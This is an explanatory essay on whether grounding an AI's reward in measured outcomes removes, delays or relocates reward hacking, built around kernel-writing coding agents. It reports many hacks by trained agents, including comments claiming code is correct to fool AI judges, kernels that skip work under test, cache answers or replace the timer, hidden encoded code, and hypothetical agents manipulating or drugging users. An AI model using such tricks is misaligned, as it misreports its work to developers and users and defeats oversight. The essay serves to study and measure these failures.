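# How to tell whether grounding an AI's objective removes, delays or relocates Goodhart effects

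## What a grounded objective is and why it might prevent over-optimisation

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems by raising a score, called the *proxy reward*. This score stands in for the system's *true value*, which is what the developers want from it but can seldom compute directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that early in training a higher proxy reward tends to go with better work. Under stronger optimisation, the system drifts towards unusual outputs, whose scores no longer track their true value. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward come with a fall in true value.

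One proposed remedy for over-optimisation is a *grounded objective*, which scores an AI by a measured outcome (tests passed, time taken, money earned) and ignores what any person or model thinks of the work. An experiment could determine whether this ends over-optimisation or only changes when and where it happens.

### A coding agent with a judge

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI systems on graphics chips. A kernel has true value if it is fast and gives correct answers on whatever inputs its users give it. The company starts by having another language model read each kernel and grade it, and uses the grade as the proxy reward.

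AI models that judge code can be misled by text that has no effect on how the code runs. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each problem. They removed the comments and had models judge the programs, then added a comment saying "correct code" at the top of each program and had the models judge them again. The share of incorrect Java programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted rose from about 15% to about 35%. Asking judges to write test cases before grading did not solve the problem. These models were of the 2024 generation, and newer ones may well ignore such a crude trick. Moon and colleagues also inserted the comments by hand, so their result shows that the weakness existed but not whether training would have led a model to exploit it.

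A comment of that kind is a *hack*, a behaviour that earns proxy reward without achieving the intended result. An agent can learn a hack without anyone intending it. This could happen in two common ways.

The first is reinforcement learning. An agent has a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every output it might produce for a given prompt. The training program samples a batch of kernels from the policy, collects their scores, and adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring kernels more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this cycle, often for hundreds of steps. If one kernel in a hundred opens with a claim that it is correct, and kernels with that claim score slightly above average, the next version of the agent will include the claim slightly more often.

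Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The developer samples *n* kernels for the same problem and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the extreme case where 1% of kernels carry the boast and a boast always wins, the company ships a boasting kernel 1% of the time with *n* = 1, about 15% with *n* = 16, and about 63% with *n* = 100. Real judges favour boasts less strongly, but any error that favours a hack makes the hack more likely to be selected as *n* grows.

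*Optimisation pressure* is the general name for how hard the agent, or the developer, pursues the proxy reward. One can count it in training steps or in samples. A third gauge is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

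To calculate the divergence, we sample outputs *y* from the new policy for a prompt *x*, work out how many times more likely each has become, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats, and an unchanged policy scores zero. If the starting agent boasted in one kernel out of a hundred and the trained agent always boasts, but otherwise writes as before, then every kernel it produces has become a hundred times more likely, and the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training. This penalty keeps the agent near its starting behaviour, which limits both hacking and honest improvement.

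### The same agent with a stopwatch

The company now replaces the judge with a program that compiles each kernel, runs it on test inputs, compares its answers with those of a trusted reference program, and times both the kernel and the reference. Researchers use the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for training in which a program checks the output and computes the score. *MusaCoder* (2026), a project on kernel writing, contrasts training on human preferences with its own reward, which comes from compiling, running and timing the code. Profit or a patient's recovery can also ground a reward, though no test suite can check either immediately.

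Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, built almost exactly this version of the example. Their reward for one attempt is

$$R = C + C \cdot \min\left(\frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},\, 3\right)$$

where *C* is 1 if the kernel's answers match the reference and 0 if they do not, and *T* is running time. A wrong kernel earns nothing, however fast it runs. A correct kernel that halves the running time earns 3, and no kernel can earn more than 4. Other teams mix the same ingredients differently. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a penalty proportional to the share of tests failed, and a speed bonus that grows with the logarithm of the speed-up and stops growing at sixteenfold.

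Under any of these formulas, the comment "correct code" adds nothing to the score, because a compiler discards comments. Claims of expertise add nothing either. Grounding therefore removes a whole family of hacks, which is the clearest reason to think it might prevent over-optimisation.

Picking the best of several outputs raises measured scores, just as it raises scores based on opinion. Liu and colleagues had their trained model revise each kernel over several turns on the middle level of KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing problems. Of the final versions, 31.6% were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. When they kept the best version from any turn, the figure rose to 47.8%. Later turns build on earlier ones, so this only approximates best-of-n, in which the samples are independent. Some rise is guaranteed, because they selected on the same quantity they reported.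 How much users benefit from the rise depends on how good the measurement is.

### The case for grounded rewards

The best-known argument for grounding comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a rater marks an agent's proposal good or bad before anyone has seen the consequences. An expert who grades a cake recipe is prejudging it, while a person who bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Human feedback can therefore be grounded, provided it comes after the consequences.

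Their main claim is that an agent that learns from raters cannot discover strategies the raters undervalue, so the raters' understanding limits the agent's ability. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. They argue that cost, exam results, energy use, sales and many other quantities could serve the same purpose as the proof checker in other fields.

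That argument concerns judges scoring good work too low, whereas over-optimisation comes from judges scoring bad work too high. The same judge can make both errors, but fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. In the Java test above, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rejected 38% of the correct programs before anyone added a comment. AlphaProof is a favourable case on both counts, since a proof that passes the checker is very nearly what its designers wanted. A fast time on a test bench is further from what the kernel company wants.

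Silver and Sutton address the danger that an agent will optimise the wrong reward. They propose that a neural network should compute the reward from both the user's reactions and signals from the environment. A user who asks for help with fitness might get an agent whose reward combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, with the mixture adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. The agent learns to raise the measured signals, while a second, slower learning loop changes which signals count. They argue that people could often correct a misaligned reward by trial and error before it did great harm, much as managers revise a target when they see staff gaming it. They do not claim that grounding ends over-optimisation. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

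### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn mostly from experience, but denies that anyone knows how to make such an AI want what its users want.

He asks what would maximise each proposed signal. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can do well by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts sleep, the agent can drug the user. If it is the user's mark in a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. He argues that the second loop does not solve this, because if every available mixture of signals rewards some dangerous behaviour, even a clever procedure for choosing among them will pick one that does. And if the user's approval is itself the top-level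 reward, the agent can gain by coercing or manipulating the user. He adds in a footnote that putting another learning system inside the reward function may change the form the gaming takes but will not eliminate it.

Byrnes accepts that developers can train an agent, see what goes wrong, fix the reward and try again, and he expects this to work well for some time. In his view, it fails once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' corrections as another obstacle. He also thinks a solution probably exists, though nobody has found it.

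Silver and Sutton expect correction to keep pace with gaming, while Byrnes expects it to do so for a while and then stop, perhaps abruptly. Neither side offers an experiment. The paint shaker is a thought experiment about agents far more capable and independent than any that existed in 2025, and the self-correcting reward is a sketch that its proposers had not built. Even without data, Byrnes's examples show that when the reward comes from a measured outcome, as Silver and Sutton recommend, an agent can raise the measurement without improving the outcome.

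### From the world to the score

There is always some equipment between an outcome and a reward. For the coding agent, the *world* is what happens when users run the kernel on their own data. The *sensor* is a set of test inputs and a clock. The *record* is a log of passes, failures and milliseconds, and the *score* is the number that a formula computes from the log. Training responds only to the score. A better kernel raises it through all four stages, but a change that starts at the sensor, the record or the score can raise it too. The sensors, tests, logs and scoring code together make up the *measurement boundary*.

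Kernel-writing agents have already found ways to game their tests. One program that Liu and colleagues print checks whether it is running in training mode, the default under test, and if so skips the real computation, which makes its measured time very fast. In *Kevin* (2025), Baronio, Marsella and colleagues caught their model copying the reference program. The copy was correct and ran at exactly the reference speed, which would earn 2 out of a possible 4 points under Liu and colleagues' formula with no further check. The *Kevin* model also wrapped broken kernels in error-handling code that fell back on the standard library. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues responded by giving zero to any kernel that contained the library's ready-made functions or any error handling, a rule that must also penalise some legitimate programs. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds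 of hack, including a kernel that copies its input unchanged and a kernel whose result the program throws away.

A model can learn to satisfy a rule against hacking and still hack. An earlier system, AutoTriton, gave zero reward to code that lacked the marker identifying a kernel. Its released model learned to include the marker but sometimes never called the kernels it wrote. Liu and colleagues counted hacks in roughly 10% of its answers on one part of KernelBench. Their own environment records which kernels execute and rejects programs that execute none. Their model kept improving with this check, whereas training without it stalled after about 50 steps. This is encouraging, but the run lasted only 300 steps and used fairly small models. The check may prevent this kind of hack permanently, or a stronger agent may find a way around it.

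Wang and colleagues list agents that rewrite tests, tamper with logs or exploit a camera's angle. An agent that can only submit text to a judge has few such opportunities, but an agent with tools may be working on the same computer that scores its results.

A measurement can also mislead when nobody cheats. Liu and colleagues describe "lazy optimisation", in which a correct kernel speeds up a trivial part of a program and leaves the slow part alone. In one case, the part that was sped up took 0.014% of the total time on the chip. Such a kernel runs at about the speed of the reference, but their formula still gives it about half of the maximum reward. The choice of reference matters even more. On the middle level, 25.6% of their larger model's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, the standard library for such work, but only 1.9% were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch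 with its own automatic optimiser switched on.

A company that replaces its judge with a stopwatch has therefore exchanged one proxy for another, very likely a better one. There are three hypotheses about what happens next. Under *removal*, true value keeps rising, or at least never falls, however hard the agent pursues the grounded score. Under *delay*, true value still eventually falls, but only at a higher optimisation pressure than it would have under the judge. Under *relocation*, over-optimisation continues because the agent stops hacking opinions of its work and starts hacking the measurement boundary.

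## Stating removal, delay and relocation so that each can fail

As worded so far, removal, delay and relocation are each compatible with almost any result. If true value falls, a supporter of removal can blame one faulty timer, and if it never falls, a supporter of delay can say the agent needed more training. To test these hypotheses, an experimenter has to state in numbers which results would count against each one. A useful starting point is the two ways a grounded score can be wrong.

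### Two gaps between the log and true value

Take the kernel-writing agent again, and express everything as a speed-up over the reference program. The *recorded outcome* $S$ is the speed-up in the log. The *real outcome* $O$ is the speed-up that a trustworthy instrument would find if it timed the whole computation on the same test inputs. The true value $V$ is the speed-up that users get on their own data. The total gap has two parts:

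$$S - V = (S - O) + (O - V)$$

The *recording gap*, $S - O$, is measurement error. The *value gap*, $O - V$, remains even when the measurement is perfect, because the test differs from what users need.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel-writing problems, describes several ways agents created a recording gap. Some kernels sent their work to a part of the chip's schedule that the timer did not measure. Others computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a stored copy during the timed runs. A few replaced the timing function itself. If such a kernel has a recorded speed-up of 10 but is no faster than the reference for anyone, the recording gap is 9 and the value gap is zero.

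An agent can also inflate its score without tampering with the clock. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored seven coding agents on how much they sped up twelve slow programs, then audited the results that looked too good. In one case, the agent studied how the validator exercised the program and, without changing the validation code, rewrote the program to run very fast on the measured path. The program was not faster in general. Suppose the log gives a speed-up of 10, an accurate clock gives the same figure, and users get 1.2. The recording gap is now zero and the value gap is 8.8.

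Grounding can therefore close one gap and leave the other open. A tamper-proof clock closes the recording gap but doesn't fix badly chosen test inputs. Testing on the exact programs that users run closes the value gap, but an agent with access to the clock can still falsify the time.

The value gap can be very large even when the recording is faultless. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares an exact scorer with deliberately degraded ones, each with a single fault. One of them rewards the final decision in a text and ignores the reasons cited for it. Given two texts, it preferred the one with the lower true reward 50.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. This figure measures how wrong the score is, but it comes from an audit without any trained model, so it does not show whether an agent would exploit the error. Further training may not repair such a fault. *Verifier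 Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that, among the answers a reward accepts, the reward is no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so it does not push the agent from accepted wrong answers back to right ones.

The gaps are hard to separate in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly divides reward hacking into flawed reward signals and poorly constrained environments, and concedes that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together specify the task. Cui and colleagues found a related difficulty. Engineers routinely tune a program to the workload they expect, and if a customer runs only the tested workload, the over-fitted program has no value gap. The experimenter must therefore decide in advance whether true value means speed on one workload or on a family of them.

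Comparing a public score with a private one measures only the total gap. *SpecBench* (2026), for instance, covers 43 kernel tasks and counts a hack when the public speed-up is above 1 but the private speed-up is 1 or less, or when the private test fails. To separate the two gaps, the experimenter needs a third measurement that re-times the same kernels on the same public inputs with an instrument the agent cannot reach.

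The gap between recorded and true value can widen before over-optimisation begins. If the recorded speed-up goes from 4 to 10 while the speed-up users get goes from 1.5 to 2, the log has become much less accurate, but users are still better off. Claims of removal or delay therefore have to be about true value rather than the gap.

### The three definitions

The experimenter trains the same starting agent in two arms, one rewarded by a judge and the other by a measured outcome. Both arms run from zero optimisation pressure up to a limit $D$, and an independent check estimates the average true value $V(p)$ at each pressure $p$. The size of any over-optimisation is the largest fall from an earlier level to a later one:

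$$F = \max_{0 \le p < q \le D}\,\big[V(p) - V(q)\big]$$

**Removal** holds if $F$ in the grounded arm is no larger than a margin $m$ that the experimenter fixes beforehand. The fall in the judge arm must also exceed $m$, since otherwise grounding had nothing to remove.

The rest of this section uses invented numbers. True value runs from 0 to 100, the starting agent scores 50, the margin is 3 points, and both arms run to 40 nats. The judge arm rises to 62 at 12 nats and falls to 45 by the end. If grounding removes the Goodhart effect, the grounded arm should never fall more than 3 points below its peak. The removal claim fails if the grounded arm rises to 70 and then drops to 60.

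*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) measures the fall differently, using the *normalised drop height*. This measure rescales true value so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtracts the final value from the peak. It gives zero for a curve that dips badly and later recovers to a new high, whereas $F$ registers the dip, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

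In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count a result as reward hacking only if true value ends up below that of a base policy. They argue that mediocre work alone should not count as hacking, and that a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with true value under the base policy's behaviour. By their standard, the judge arm in the example is hacked, since its true value of 45 is below the base policy's 50, but a grounded arm that falls from 70 to 60 is not. This threshold suits someone deciding whether to train against a proxy at all, and it allows useful guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that optimising its repaired proxy cannot leave the agent worse than the reference policy. The threshold is too lenient for the present question, because a company that trains past a peak of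 70 down to 60 has lost 10 points to over-optimisation, whatever the starting score was.

**Delay** holds if both arms have a turning point at or below $D$ and the grounded arm's comes later by at least a stated amount, say 4 nats. An arm's turning point is the pressure at which true value reached its highest level before first falling more than $m$ below that level. This is close to the "hacking threshold" that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines for methods such as best-of-n. The paper also states a theorem that the curve for such methods turns at most once. The theorem seems to need some limit on how erratically true value varies with the proxy score, and it does not cover reinforcement learning in general, so defining the turning point by the first substantial fall is safer.

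In the example, a grounded arm that peaks at 28 nats confirms delay. One that peaks at 13 nats refutes it, and so does one that has not peaked by 40. The last result counts as a refutation even though the arm might have peaked at 50, because a prediction that true value will fall eventually, with no limit in nats, cannot fail. Testing for a peak at 50 nats requires a longer run, for example to 60.

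**Relocation** is a claim about where hacks occur, so its definition uses hack rates. Let $H_{\text{old}}$ be the share of outputs that try to fool a judge, and $H_{\text{boundary}}$ the share that exploit the tests, clock, logs or scoring code. At matched pressure, and by more than margins fixed beforehand, relocation requires both

$$H_{\text{old}}^{\text{grounded}} < H_{\text{old}}^{\text{judge}} \quad\text{and}\quad H_{\text{boundary}}^{\text{grounded}} > H_{\text{boundary}}^{\text{judge}}$$

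The relocation claim fails if boasting comments disappear and nothing replaces them. It also fails if the agent attacks the clock but still boasts as often as before, because hacking has then spread rather than moved.

The experimenter has to count the two kinds of hack separately. Suppose grounding cuts attempts to fool a judge from 30% of outputs to 2% and raises boundary hacks from zero to 20%. A pooled rate would fall from 30% to 22% and look like a modest success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, advises against pooling different mechanisms into one rate for a similar reason. It also recommends reporting how much opportunity the agent had to inspect the tests or scoring code. If only the grounded agent can open the test files, the comparison mixes the effect of the reward with that of the access. The displaced share measures how much of the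 hacking has moved.

### Results that fit none of the three, or more than one

Grounding may have no effect. In that case, true performance in both arms starts to fall at about the same pressure and falls by about the same amount, and both arms contain the same kinds of hack. This could happen if the judge was already running the tests before giving its grade, so that replacing it changed little.

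Grounding may also make Goodhart effects worse, by causing an earlier turning point or a deeper fall. A judge biased towards boasts might add a few points for each one, while a broken clock can give the maximum score to the first kernel that exploits it. Reinforcement learning will quickly spread a behaviour with such a large reward. Khalaf and colleagues' list of possible curves includes one that declines from the start, so that any optimisation does harm, and one that falls and then rises. Under the definitions above, the second curve refutes removal if the initial fall exceeds the margin, even if the agent ends up better than it began.

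True value can fall without a rise in either kind of hack. *EvalSafetyGap* lists neglect of unmeasured qualities as a separate mechanism. For example, an agent rewarded for speed might write kernels that really are fast but use far too much memory. Users would be worse off even though the agent exploited neither the judge nor the clock.

A plateau, by contrast, counts as removal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, note that past a certain optimisation pressure, performance may either level off or degrade, and only degradation is over-optimisation. If performance levels off, further optimisation wastes computing time but does not make the results worse for the user.

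Mixtures are likely, because relocation concerns hacks while removal and delay concern the value curve. In the running example, the turning point might move from 12 to 28 nats while boundary hacks rise from zero to 10% of outputs. This would be delay with partial relocation, and the relocation may eventually cause the curve to fall. Removal can also coincide with relocation. If boundary hacks appear but stay rare, true value may not fall by 3 points within the tested range. A developer would then see a success if they measured only true value and a failure if they measured only hacks. Removal and delay are the only pair that cannot both hold in the same experiment, because delay requires a turning point in the grounded arm and removal rules one out.

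### What a finite experiment can refute

One confirmed turning point in the grounded arm refutes the claim of removal for that agent, task and range of pressure. A turning point is confirmed if the fall in true value exceeds the margin, recurs when the experimenter repeats the run, and isn't explained by a fault in the independent check. The claim remains refuted even if true value recovers with longer training.

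No comparable result can prove removal in general. If the grounded arm reaches 40 nats without a fall, the experiment supports only the statement "no fall of more than 3 points up to 40 nats", so a claim of removal should always give the highest pressure tested. Even within the tested range, failing to find a fall is not enough, because an experiment with few runs and a noisy check will often miss one. To support removal, the upper end of the confidence interval for $F$ has to lie below the margin. If the interval includes the margin, the result is undecided.

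Karwowski and colleagues give a reason to be wary of extrapolating. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which value increases. An optimiser starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. True value rises too, as long as this direction is within 90 degrees of the direction of true value. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the surface, and the new direction may reduce true value. Each further face changes the direction again, and true value may start to fall there too. They also prove that the proxy gain from each unit of movement shrinks along the steepest path, and they infer that falls in true value become more likely as optimisation pressure grows. The argument concerns small, fully specified problems and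 an idealised optimiser, so it explains why a steady curve might turn down but doesn't predict when a language model's will.

Delay is easier to confirm than removal, because an experiment that finds both turning points in the predicted order has confirmed everything delay predicts. But delay is harder to refute conclusively. If an experiment passes 40 nats without a turn, that refutes the prediction of a turn by 40 nats but not the prediction of a turn by 80.

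Relocation is also easier to confirm than to exclude, because inspectors may fail to recognise boundary hacks that are present. *SOL-ExecBench* reports submissions that carried precompiled machine code inside encoded strings, which bypassed any review of the source, so an auditor reading those programs line by line could have reported a hack rate of zero.

### The theorem on unhackable rewards

Removal would need no upper limit on pressure if the grounded reward could never favour a worse policy over a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when this is possible. (The conference version bears the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

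$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the average total reward that a policy earns. In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers true value. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. The proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, it has eight possible policies, and checking every pair shows that the proxy is unhackable. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can instead clean each room with some probability. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it switches to always cleaning the attic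 and never the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and its worth to the owner falls to 1.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an *open set*, which means that for some policy in the set, all the action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Under these conditions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward has a single direction of improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

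Skalse and colleagues show that the result also covers the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones, so restricting attention to good policies does not help. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds the set of policies that stay sufficiently close to a base policy, so penalizing divergence does not avoid the result either. The exception is finite sets of policies, for which some unhackable proxy ranks policies differently from the true reward, subject to a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found missing from the original statement. Skalse considers this exception unlikely to help in practice, because the proof works by changing the true reward very slightly.

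The theorem applies equally to opinions and measurements. A reward based on a stopwatch and a test suite would have to rank every policy exactly as users would, including policies that differ only in memory use or on untested inputs. The theorem also covers tampering, provided the state description includes the clock and the log. Unconditional removal is therefore unlikely for any realistic grounded reward.

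This is much weaker than a prediction that a given experiment will find a turning point. The definition of hackability counts any reversal, however small. A proxy that sometimes loses the user a thousandth of a point is hackable, yet it could satisfy removal with a margin of 3 points. Skalse and colleagues suggest a tolerance of this kind as a topic for further work. The result also may not apply to language models. A network has far fewer weights than possible outputs, so the policies it can reach may contain no open set. For infinite sets without one, Skalse and colleagues found some examples where the result holds and others where it fails.

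More importantly, the theorem establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training would ever go from one to the other. One policy in the pair might have a low proxy reward and an extremely high true value, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, and no amount of training on dishes would produce it. In the paper's words, hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Stronger conclusions need further assumptions about what the agent can reach, as in the theorem on fixed outcome objectives.

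Karwowski and colleagues' experiments show how much the two can differ. They drew random pairs of rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, blended each pair to make proxies of varying quality, and optimised the proxies under increasing pressure. True value rose and then fell, as Goodhart's law predicts, in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards and is weak evidence of the rate for coding agents. But the theorem applies to nearly all such proxies, and in about four out of five cases the optimiser reached the end of the tested range without this rise and fall.

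## Choosing an independent check and a scale of optimisation pressure

To apply these definitions, an experimenter has to measure true value and optimisation pressure. This takes more than the reward and step number that every training run logs, because errors in the reward can't be detected from the reward alone, and two arms at the same step can be under very different pressures.

### Why the reward cannot check itself

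Suppose the kernel company rewards every kernel that passes its tests, and some of those kernels give wrong answers on users' data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the company cannot, in general, detect this from the training run alone, even with a record of every prompt, answer and reward, along with the network's weights and gradients. The proof assumes that the *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects each answer, accepts every correct one. A hack is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

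Suppose the company trains the same agent, with the same random seed, in two worlds. Every accepted kernel is correct in the clean world, but some are wrong in the hacked world. At the first step, the agent receives the same problem in both worlds and writes the same kernel. The verifier is the same program, so it returns the same reward, and the training program makes the same update. Every later step therefore also starts from identical agents, and the two records match exactly.

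A monitor that reads only this record must give the same output in both worlds, so it either misses the hacks in the hacked world or raises a false alarm in the clean one. Adding randomness to its decision doesn't help, because its chance of detecting real hacks will equal its chance of a false alarm.

The company may know from a customer's complaint that hacks exist without knowing which kernels are hacks. If we divide the accepted kernels into correct and wrong in any way and then swap the labels, the swapped world also contains hacks and produces the same record. A monitor's verdict on a particular kernel is therefore right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

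No rule that uses only the training record can guarantee, in both worlds, that the company's adjustments to training will make hacks rarer without making correct kernels rarer. Because of the swap, an adjustment that makes hacks rarer in one world makes correct kernels rarer in the other.

A KL penalty is one such rule. If the policy has moved *D* nats from its starting point, the probability of a hack has risen or fallen by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. This limit is weak, since it allows a change of 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and any change at all from 2 nats upwards.

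These results rule out guarantees, but they do not mean that every monitor fails. An engineer who sees a kernel replace the timing function knows it is a hack because she knows what a timer is for, which is not in the training record. The paper allows for this. If knowledge of the task excludes one of the two worlds, the proof no longer applies. The paper also assumes a pass/fail reward that never changes, but the argument about identical records seems to need only that the reward does not depend on the hidden truth, so it should also apply to a stopwatch. The experimenter would therefore see a steadily rising grounded reward under either removal or relocation.

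### What audits add, and how many to do

An *audit* determines whether a particular accepted answer is correct. A single audit that finds a wrong kernel rules out the clean world, and each further audit rules out every world inconsistent with its result.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* includes a small test of this idea. A language model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits to steer the model away from hacks, 97.2% of answers were correct if every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% if each had a one-in-four chance of being audited. The audits were always right and the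 task had one obvious hack, so auditing a quarter of a coding agent's work may help much less.

An experimenter who wants to tell removal, delay and relocation apart should keep audits independent by not acting on their results until the experiment is over. Audits that influence training become part of the reward, and the agent can learn to exploit their errors. Choosing which version of the agent to keep based on audit results has a similar effect.

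Every accepted answer needs a known, nonzero chance of being audited, and each hack found then counts as one divided by that chance. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 rewarded kernels, and 200 of them have suspiciously large speed-ups. The experimenter audits all 200 and finds 40 hacks, then audits each of the others with a probability of 5%, about 490 kernels, and finds 2 more. Each of these 2 counts as 20, so the estimate is 80 hacks, or 0.8% of the kernels. Dividing the 42 hacks found by the 690 audits would give 6.1%. Weighting makes the estimate noisy, since one more hack found among the unsuspicious kernels would raise it by a quarter.

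Often the audits find nothing. If an experimenter audits 3,000 randomly chosen rewarded episodes and finds no hacks, the hacked share *h* could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of *h* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-h)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The same shortcut, dividing three by the number of audits, works for any large sample in which the audits find no hacks. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 audits. Even 3,000 audits take 250 hours at five minutes each, and the result applies to only one version of the agent.

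The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every hack. If the auditor misses one in five, the bound rises to about 0.125%. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent, which they may well not be. Suppose the 3,000 episodes are 30 attempts at each of 100 problems, and the agent hacks a given problem either every time or never. The sample then contains only 100 independent observations, and the bound is about 3%. Even a true rate of 0.1% can matter under more optimisation pressure. If hacks occur at that rate and always get the top score, best-of-n selection with 1,000 samples will choose a hack 63% of the time.

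### Five kinds of independent check

An *exact oracle* is a procedure that always gives the right answer about true value. The digit task has one, because a short program can check the whole sequence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, created one by defining true value as the score given by a large reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They used this model to label training data for smaller reward models, then optimised agents against the smaller ones. An exact oracle takes little enough compute to run thousands of times, but it exists only where true value is simple or artificial.

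*Hidden recomputation* repeats the measurement where the agent cannot reach it, usually with new inputs. The kernel company would run each kernel again on a separate machine, which roughly doubles the resources needed for measurement. In *SpecBench*, the visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent in the study passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates were lower on the hidden ones.

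*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can fail a hidden test because of an ordinary bug rather than a hack. The study therefore uses a monitor to inspect solutions that pass the visible tests, and counts a hack only where the code copies test values or returns fixed answers. This distinction is very important for assessing relocation, which is a claim about hacks, but not for the value curve, because users lose as much from a bug as from a hack. Hidden tests can also miss the same problems as the visible ones. If the same engineers write both and never think about memory use, neither set will detect a kernel that uses too much memory.

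Human experts can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. But they are slow and expensive, sometimes disagree, and can miss a hack in code they cannot read, such as the encoded machine code that SOL-ExecBench found.

Delayed real outcomes, such as the running times that customers record over the following months, come closest to true value. But they exist only for released agents, and customers' hardware and workloads change in the meantime. No company will release fifty versions of an agent, most of them inferior, to trace one curve. Delayed outcomes are more useful for testing whether a check that is easier to run is accurate.

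A panel of stronger AI judges costs far less than a team of experts and can grade open-ended work. The hope is that several judges will correct one another's mistakes. This works only if they make different mistakes, and they often don't. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of statistical information is

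$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

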